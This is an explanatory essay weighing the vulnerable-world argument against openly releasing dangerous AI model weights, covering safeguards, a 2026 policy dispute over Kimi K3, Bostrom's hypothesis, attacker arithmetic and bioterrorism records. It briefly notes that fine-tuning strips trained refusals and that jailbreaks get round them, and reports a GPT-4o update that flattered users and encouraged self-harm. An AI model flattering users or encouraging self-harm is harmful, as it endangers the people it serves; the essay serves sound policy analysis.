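# The Vulnerable-World Argument Against Open Release of Dangerous AI Capabilities

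## Open-weight models and the dispute over releasing them

The vulnerable-world argument against open release concerns AI models that could help one person or a small group kill on a very large scale. It holds that if a developer lets anyone download such a model, somebody among the millions who can get it will use it for that purpose, and nobody can take the model back. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Biological weapons are the main example, and hacking is the usual comparison. Opponents of the argument worry about concentrated power, because if only a few companies and governments hold the strongest models, everyone else uses AI on their terms.

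Anyone deciding whether to allow the open release of a particular model is choosing between these two dangers. The first question, a fairly technical one, is what people get when they download a model.

### What people get when they download a model

A model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights (or parameters). The developer adjusts them repeatedly during training until the outputs are good, and from then on they determine how the model turns an input into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute described below, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).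 *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer external hard drive.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a host, such as a chat website or an interface for other software. In between, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own data, without giving them the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers keep the training data and code to themselves, and some attach licence conditions. For misuse the distinction hardly matters, because the weights are enough to run the model and a licence will not stop someone who is planning a mass killing.

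Once people have a model's weights on their own machines, they can run it unmonitored, because their requests no longer pass through a company. They can also retrain it and share copies, changed or unchanged. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that unskilled users need not modify anything themselves, since a better-equipped team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everybody. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

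Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and some expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the strongest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But people can rent the computing power from a cloud company, so a model's size only partly limits who can misuse it.

### Safeguards that need a host

Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. The rest run outside the model on the host's computers, so they aren't included when someone downloads the weights. The comparison below draws on Casper and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues.

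| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In force, though cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") sometimes get round them | Still there at first, but further training can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The host applies them to all traffic | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The host can spot suspicious patterns | Nobody sees the use |
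| Identity checks and account bans | The host can turn people away | There is no account to refuse or close |
| Fixes | The host updates everyone's version at once | Each user decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | The host can shut the model down | Download sites can delete it, but existing copies remain |

Two OpenAI models that Casper and colleagues compare illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and hoped that people switched.

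Hosting a model does not guarantee that it won't be misused. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate. Customers can also sometimes remove a closed model's refusals through the developer's paid fine-tuning service. But a host can notice the abuse, close the account and repair the model.

### Advice, design and uplift

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. Uplift means how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people the model and others only the internet, and comparing how far each group gets. So a model can contain a lot of dangerous biological information and still give little uplift if its users could have quickly found the same information online.

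Two different kinds of model could give uplift in biology. A chatbot is a general-purpose model, trained largely on text, that explains, plans and helps work out why something failed. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and proposes or assesses sequences or structures. A chatbot would probably help most where a person lacks training, and a design tool where a person already has the skill to use its output. An AI agent, which is a language model that can operate other software, might combine the two by running the design tool for a novice.

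Public debate about open weights is mostly about general-purpose models, but much biological design software is already open. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of 57 leading tools that the analysts examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The last percentage covers only a handful of tools, because only some of the 57 were classed as potentially dangerous, but a release rule written for chatbots would miss them.

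### Why people want the weights

People want open-weight models for reasons that have little to do with biology. Businesses pay only for the computing, not the model, and can use a small, cheap one for work that doesn't need the best. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, so patient records never go to an outside company. Researchers need the weights because some work on how models function internally is impossible through a company's interface. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, which let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the best then available. Developers can adapt an open model to languages that large companies neglect. Users also don't depend on a supplier, since no company can raise the price of a model they have already downloaded, change its rules or cut off access to it. The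 blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open release, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that this independence could decide whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) at roughly 40% lower cost. But a joint British and American government evaluation soon found it well behind the leading models at hacking.

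In 2025, officials in Washington discussed limits on Chinese models, but colleagues who disliked regulation killed every proposal. Kimi K3 revived the idea, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by covert distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and so was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also weighed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

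All of these measures classified models by country of origin rather than by what they could help a malicious person do. Such a ban would not have covered an equally capable American open-weight model, and would have done little to stop a terrorist who downloaded Kimi K3 from a foreign site.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers of closed models, warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

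On July 24, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia's copy, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the weekend, OpenAI only days after its warnings. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories on its page for the letter (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

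The signatories made the case for cost, competition and customer control, with open-source software as their precedent. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks": a developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace. Their answer was that defenders against AI-equipped hackers need comparable models themselves, and that closed models are no safe harbour, since they can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Putting advanced AI behind a few of them creates a few single points of failure. (On breaches, Bengio and colleagues agree that a thief with a closed model's weights could do much the same harm, but they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.)

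Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, a danger he said does not depend on whether the weights are open. His second fear was that models would be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or would pursue aims their developers never intended. He thought open weights made these risks greater, because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter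 controls on advanced chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He said the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

The administration backed off, and by mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's voluntary framework for testing new models expressly did not restrict open models once they were released. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November the administration did restrict remote access to advanced American chips,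 which is close to one of the measures Amodei had wanted.

### Where the two sides part

Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Neither side wanted to ban open-weight models as a category, and both wanted targeted legal remedies for illegitimate distillation.

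One disagreement is over whether openness favours defenders. The signatories reason from software, where many people looking at the same code find and repair its flaws. Amodei doubts that this carries over to biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. The letter does not mention biology, and its example of defence is cybersecurity, so the signatories could be right about software and Amodei about biology. Amodei's claim is a worry about future models rather than a finding about Kimi K3, and he says that tests should settle it.

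The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants testing before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is harmful but workable with a closed model, because the host can then change the model. This seems the weakest point in the letter, since the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the test. Alexander noticed that the phrase about models without dangerous capabilities leaves this ambiguous, and added that the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models that fail can't be released, and dangerous hacking ability counts as failing, a testing rule could eventually block every strong open-weight model even if no one calls for a ban.

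Companies on both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips its customers use to run open ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right about why particular companies signed or abstained, but their motives don't settle whether biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks.

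Even Z.AI, which has strong commercial reasons to favour openness, has accepted a limit on it. Under the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, developers suspend a release when a model crosses a red line. Tse and colleagues argue that a given capability should count as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. There is thus some support for a limit, even among those who publish weights, but very little agreement about the capability level at which the danger from one malicious user outweighs the danger of leaving control with a few.

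## State the argument from one malicious person among millions

The reasoning behind a limit on open release comes largely from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy* about what would happen if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced an early version of the idea in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Bostrom writes about technology in general and doesn't discuss the release of AI models, so anyone who uses his paper against open weights has to add several steps of their own.

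### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

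To show what a black ball would be like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough to make one.

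Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs wonder why, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. In the optimistic version, after the first few cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and the fighting stops only when nobody can put a bomb together any more.

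Physics happens to make nuclear weapons hard to build. Bostrom worries that in some other field, with synthetic biology as his leading candidate, similarly destructive weapons may be easy to make.

### The hypothesis and its bar for devastation

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people keep developing new technology, they will sooner or later gain abilities that will very probably devastate civilization. He thinks they can avoid this only by moving far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for the present world order.

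He says that order has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so countries have no dependable way to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives are also diverse. Many people act mostly out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

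Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now more than 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention.

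This bar is far too high for deciding whether to release one model. A model that helped somebody kill a million people would not devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense, but hardly anyone would think it fit for release. So the argument against releasing such a model can succeed even if the vulnerable-world hypothesis is false.

### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom describes several types of vulnerability, including ones that involve powerful states with a reason to strike first, millions of people each doing slight damage, or an accident. The type relevant to open weights is Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the world as it is, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

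How easy mass destruction must be to threaten civilization depends on how much harm a single success does. Bostrom shows this with two scenarios that differ only in the weapon produced. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite qualify as a civilizational vulnerability because most cities would probably survive, although a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single point. This does qualify, and he expects that civilization would probably last only a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

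Bombs that can each destroy a city devastate civilization only if hundreds of people each use one, whereas a disease that spreads by itself needs only one group to succeed. A model that helps a competent team through a difficult year of work could therefore be more dangerous than one that lets anybody cause much less harm in an afternoon. A test that only measures how far complete beginners get could miss the more dangerous model.

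Hacking is a useful contrast with biology because it has many more potential attackers, but each successful attack usually does far less harm. Bostrom observes that people already hack maliciously for extortion, ideology and curiosity, and that far more people are willing to do this than would set off a nuclear weapon.

### Five premises

For a particular AI model, the argument against open release runs like this:

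1. The model gives one person or a small group enough capability to kill on a very large scale.
2. Open release puts that capability within reach of millions of people.
3. A tiny share of those people would use it for mass killing.
4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. If the developer kept the weights, most of those people would not get the capability.

It follows that open release makes a mass killing more likely than restriction would. The conclusion that the weights should not be released also requires judging that this added danger outweighs what people lose without access to them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the whole argument briefly. It says that if an AI system gained expert-level ability in virology, public release could let inexpert people engineer catastrophic biological weapons, and that releasing the weights of a model that can create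 weapons of mass destruction would therefore be irresponsible. The paper accepts that open weights bring clear benefits, and calls for thorough testing before release, with no advance commitment to release the weights whatever the results.

All five premises are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments can measure how much a model helps people, but the results hold only for the model tested. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that improvements after release can raise a model's abilities well beyond what the first safety evaluations revealed, so the capability premise has to cover the model as others will later modify it.

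Download counts give a rough idea of how many people can use a model. They include many people who can't run the largest models and miss people who use a copy someone else hosts. The argument's most nearly settled premise is that a release can't be undone, a claim also made in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The share of users who would attempt mass killing is much harder to estimate, because such people are very few and mostly unknown until they act.

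Whether restriction keeps the capability from most people depends largely on what other developers do, but also on how well a closed model's safeguards hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

The argument depends on every premise. For example, if a comparable model is already available for download, withholding this one protects nobody, however dangerous it is.

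### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that ten million people use a model and that one in a million of them would try to use it for mass killing. That makes ten attackers. (The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, though Bostrom finds it plausible that the undeterrable share is larger.) If each attacker succeeds with probability *p*, each fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* attackers fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

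1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten attackers each have a 10% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers.

| Attackers | Each succeeds with probability 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

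In the upper left of the table, the risk is roughly the number of attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success, so ten times as many users raises the risk about as much as ten times the chance of success. This is the main reason open release worries people even when a model helps each user only a little. If a developer instead gave the same model to a thousand people without vetting them, the expected number of attackers would be 0.001. Even if each attacker had a 10% chance of success, the risk would be about 0.01%.

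The same formula works with years in place of attackers. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes a nearly 10% chance over a decade and a 63% chance over a century. Since nobody can recall the weights, the risk keeps accumulating at this rate until defences improve enough to lower the annual chance.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's help is good enough for every attacker, and a 90% chance that some common obstacle stops them all. Each attacker still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 10%, not 65%. Attackers may also inspire each other, which would raise the risk. Bostrom expects the urge to imitate to be strongest after one attack has happened, so the number of attackers might grow beyond ten.

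The formula also gives the total danger, but the decision depends on how much danger the release adds. If each of the ten attackers would have had a 1% chance of success without the model, the risk that at least one would succeed was already about 10%. A model that raised each attacker's chance to 10% would bring that risk to about 65%, an increase of about 55 percentage points.

All this seems to conflict with Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5% or 10%, not by half. But he is reasoning about an unknown future technology. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to cause devastation with it, and he treats each of several orders of magnitude as about equally likely to contain the answer. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide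 and 5% of a range six orders wide.

Halving the number of attackers nearly halves the risk from a known model with a low success rate. For something as dangerous as bio-doom, a rule that kept the model from half its users would barely reduce the risk, and only cutting the number of attackers a thousandfold or more would make much difference.

The same arithmetic also makes restriction hard to maintain. Bostrom points out in a note that when many parties can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He calls this the unilateralist's curse when the parties share goals but judge the step differently. A large enough group will include one that misjudges the step badly, and the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that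 at least one will is 67%.

### What Bostrom recommends

The vulnerable-world hypothesis is not itself a case for closed models, though people sometimes treat it as one. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it's false. Even if it were true, that wouldn't mean that any particular model was the black ball.

His general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck that streams video and sound to software, and officers intervene when the software flags something. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He spends very little of the paper on the drawbacks because he considers them well known. The few he lists are serious, including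 despots protected from rebellion and a world government that falls into bad hands with no rival to show a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Critics often overlook that Bostrom's claim about mass surveillance is conditional, as one commenter complained under the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. The commenter reads Bostrom as calling mass surveillance necessary only if a single use of some biological technology could kill billions. That is slightly too narrow, because Bostrom also thinks it would be necessary in a world where city-destroying weapons were easy to make.

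Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other people can rediscover whatever the censors hide. Keeping a model closed does not improve policing or global governance, so if the world is vulnerable in his sense, closed models would only postpone the problem. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* raises a similar worry, that some future technologies may be so destructive and so easy to misuse that controls at a few chokepoints would not be enough.

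Still, some of his smaller suggestions come close to the case for hosting. He proposes that a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service so that nobody needs to buy a synthesis machine, which is nearly the same arrangement as a closed model. He also expects that only specialists could use some black-ball technologies at first, and that screening those specialists could buy several years. He says even a month's delay might matter if the danger is high until defences arrive.

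A stopgap could also last longer for AI models than for scientific ideas. A bright student might rediscover a simple idea, but anyone who wants to recreate a leading model has to pay to train it. How much longer it lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

So the paper supports temporarily withholding particular dangerous capabilities, but not closed models as a general policy. Anyone who cites it for the general policy should also say what they would do once withholding stops working, since Bostrom's own answer involves far more control than most defenders of closed models ask for.

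### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubting that individuals were becoming more dangerous. Many people in technology had warned that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, whose index of how lethal weapons are in theory rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon was only as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

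People raised similar alarms about many earlier technologies, and they could be wrong about this one too. That is a good reason to demand evidence that a particular model helps with mass killing, but a much weaker reason to think that no model ever will. One reader pointed out to Hanson that a figure per dollar counts the cost of building a weapon, which thieves don't pay. Someone who downloads a model doesn't pay the cost of building it either.

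A trend might not show up beforehand, either. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen describes an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts out fires. Grains of magnesium cover the ground, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a large fire. Eventually they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, which start a fire that burns in the carbon dioxide itself and consumes everything in its path. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but records from that planet would have shown no upward trend in fires until the day somebody lit one. A flat record is therefore compatible with a sudden jump, though it doesn't make one likely.

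Hanson also objected more broadly, drawing on the lawyers' maxim that bad cases make bad law. Unlikely but extreme scenarios can favour more governance or less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. He thought Bostrom should have looked for unfamiliar drawbacks of governance as well as unfamiliar benefits.

Hanson's worry seems to me a strong objection to worldwide surveillance, which would be hard to dismantle, but a weaker one to withholding a single model, because the developer can publish the weights later. If developers reasoned from the worst case about every strong model, though, a handful of companies would end up holding all of them, and Hanson's worry would apply in full.

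### A question of degree

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that it's testable in the usual sense, since it covers every technology anyone might ever invent. In *Which Future?* (2026) he instead asks how vulnerable the world is, and treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten humanity's existence, and by 1960 they plausibly could. He now thinks bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups.

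The degree of danger also depends on circumstances. For example, whether a virus starts a pandemic depends a good deal on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it. This view is more useful for release decisions than Bostrom's yes-or-no hypothesis, because it allows for a model that is too dangerous to publish today but safe to publish once defences have improved.

Nielsen also argues, more awkwardly for defenders of closed models, that the danger comes from understanding biology deeply, because someone who learns to control a virus for gene therapy can often use the same control to do harm. On this view, guardrails on an AI system are a bit like safety features on matches. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, codes and institutions instead, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

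The comparison holds up to a point, but people learned fire safety from many fires, each of which left most of the country intact. A disease that killed billions would leave little room to learn by trial and error. If outside defences are the real solution, as Nielsen believes, keeping dangerous weights closed could still give people time to build them.

### Invention is not a blind draw

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention as essentially random, when technologies build on one another in ways that people can chart. He compares charting them to the work of a good mechanic, who doesn't know every part of a car but has a clear idea of which parts do what and which ones tend to fail. He argues that researchers could map the "tech tree" in a similar way, find the black balls in advance and leave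 them in the urn.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this. When he discusses slowing down dangerous technologies, he amends the urn so that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour and elastic bands tie some balls together, so pulling one out drags others with it. Ćirković acknowledges the passage in a note but thinks it changes the original metaphor too little. An obvious weakness of his own proposal is that a map may leave out exactly the inventions nobody foresaw. He answers that sceptics must prove such a map impossible, which seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

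For open weights, however, the objection strengthens the case for caution, because a developer can test a model before deciding whether to release it. The tests are imperfect, since people may later improve the model in ways the testers didn't foresee, but they provide much more information than Szilard had on his walk.

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without any black ball, because ordinary useful inventions make societies depend on more and more connected systems. If a system needs all of its parts, its chance of failing is one minus the chance that every part works, which is the same at-least-one formula as before. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory. Better policing would not reduce this kind of risk.

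Manheim says his hypothesis is compatible with Bostrom's, so it adds a danger without removing the one from malicious users. By his reasoning, a world that depends on three or four hosted models is fragile, because one failure would reach everybody. But a world where everyone copies a single open-weight model would also be fragile, because all the copies share its flaws.

### A residual that can grow

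Ćirković's remaining objection concerns the people in the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom says little about who they are, and the group isn't fixed. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism creates many of its members, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade. Ćirković warns that if surveillance creeps towards totalitarianism, it could turn more people into potential mass killers and so make the world more vulnerable.

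His evidence is thin, consisting of a novel and some scholarship on the psychology of totalitarian regimes. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving, doubling the residual would raise the risk from an unknown black-ball technology only slightly. But if a model gives each attacker a small chance of success, doubling the number of attackers roughly doubles the danger. And if that number can rise or fall with political conditions, a developer can't look up the share of malicious users once and multiply it by the number of users.

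## Estimate how many people would attempt mass killing

Deciding whether to release an AI model requires an estimate of how many people would use it for mass killing, even though no register of them exists. The number matters because, if the model gives each attacker a 1% chance of success, four hundred attackers would make at least one success almost certain.

### From users to attackers

The natural method starts with the number of users and multiplies by the fraction who remain at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people use a model, half of them can run it with no company watching, one in 100,000 of those wants mass death, one in ten of those would act, and one in ten of those has the money, space and patience to finish. That gives an expected 0.5 attackers. But nobody knows any of these fractions well, and the errors multiply. Someone who guessed three times too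 low at each of the four steps would end up with an estimate 81 times too low.

The number of people who could get a working copy of the model if they tried is a better starting point than the number of downloads, and it is probably in the billions. Download counts mostly reflect people who wanted the model for coding or office work, but someone who has decided on mass murder will get it even if they have never used AI before. The need for expensive hardware doesn't shrink the number much, since an attacker can rent it.

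The later steps depend on what kind of attacker one has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, criticises developers for often leaving this unstated. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. He wants developers to write the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Written profiles also help with counting attackers, because there are many more untrained loners with a few weeks of interest than cults with laboratories and years to spend, and a model might help either group much more than the other.

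Bostrom skips most of these steps. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass killing whatever the punishment, which today would mean over 8,000 people. He bases this on the variety of human motives, including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen, and not on a count of actual people. He also assumes a weapon that almost anyone could make, so money, space and patience hardly matter. If a model's help still left somebody with months of laboratory work, fewer people would follow through.

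### The record of attempts

Past attempts are much rarer than one in a million, though how rare depends on what one counts. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts most broadly, with 565 attacks, plots and threats involving these weapons by non-state actors between 1990 and 2020, of which 123 involved biological agents.

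That is four a year in a world of roughly 6.5 billion people, or one event for every 50 million people over three decades. Even this overstates the number of mass killers. Ricin and botulinum toxin, poisons that don't spread from person to person, account for 64 of the 123 events, and four involved sewage. The 123 events killed 19 people, a mean of 0.15 each. Scott Alexander, going through Wikipedia's list for Astral Codex Ten, found that the median non-state incident killed nobody. Of the 42 incidents in the other count, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five. The median is reassuring about ordinary attackers, most of whom Alexander considers incompetent, but it is a poor guide to the worst case, which accounts for nearly all the danger from a contagious disease.

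The most ambitious attempt at mass killing came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with its former leaders for a study published by the think tank CNAS (2011). Bleek, who helped with the early stages of that study, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. The cult seems to have turned to mass violence after Japan's 1990 election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

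Aum had resources that few terrorists can match. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult carried out several biological attacks from 1990 to 1993, which apparently hurt nobody. It did kill people with the nerve agent sarin, most notoriously in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

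After the failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. He still wanted to kill, so biological attacks are probably rare partly because they are hard, and a tool that made them easier could lead people like him to try again. Bleek attributes the failures as much to the cult's bungling as to the inherent difficulty of such attacks.

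Aum had 10,000 members, but only about a dozen, all from its inner circle, personally carried out its crimes. The ordinary members who helped often seem not to have known what they were helping with. A decade after the anthrax letters, Bleek knew of only two cases, the letters and Aum, in which anyone outside a government had tried to make and spread weapons of this kind. Al-Qaeda never got that far, though Bostrom thinks it would probably have used such weapons if it had. A dozen people from Aum, plus whoever sent the letters, come to about one in 500 million of the people then alive.

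People have overestimated this danger before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. The forecasters seem to have reasoned from what a determined group might do, but very few such groups existed.

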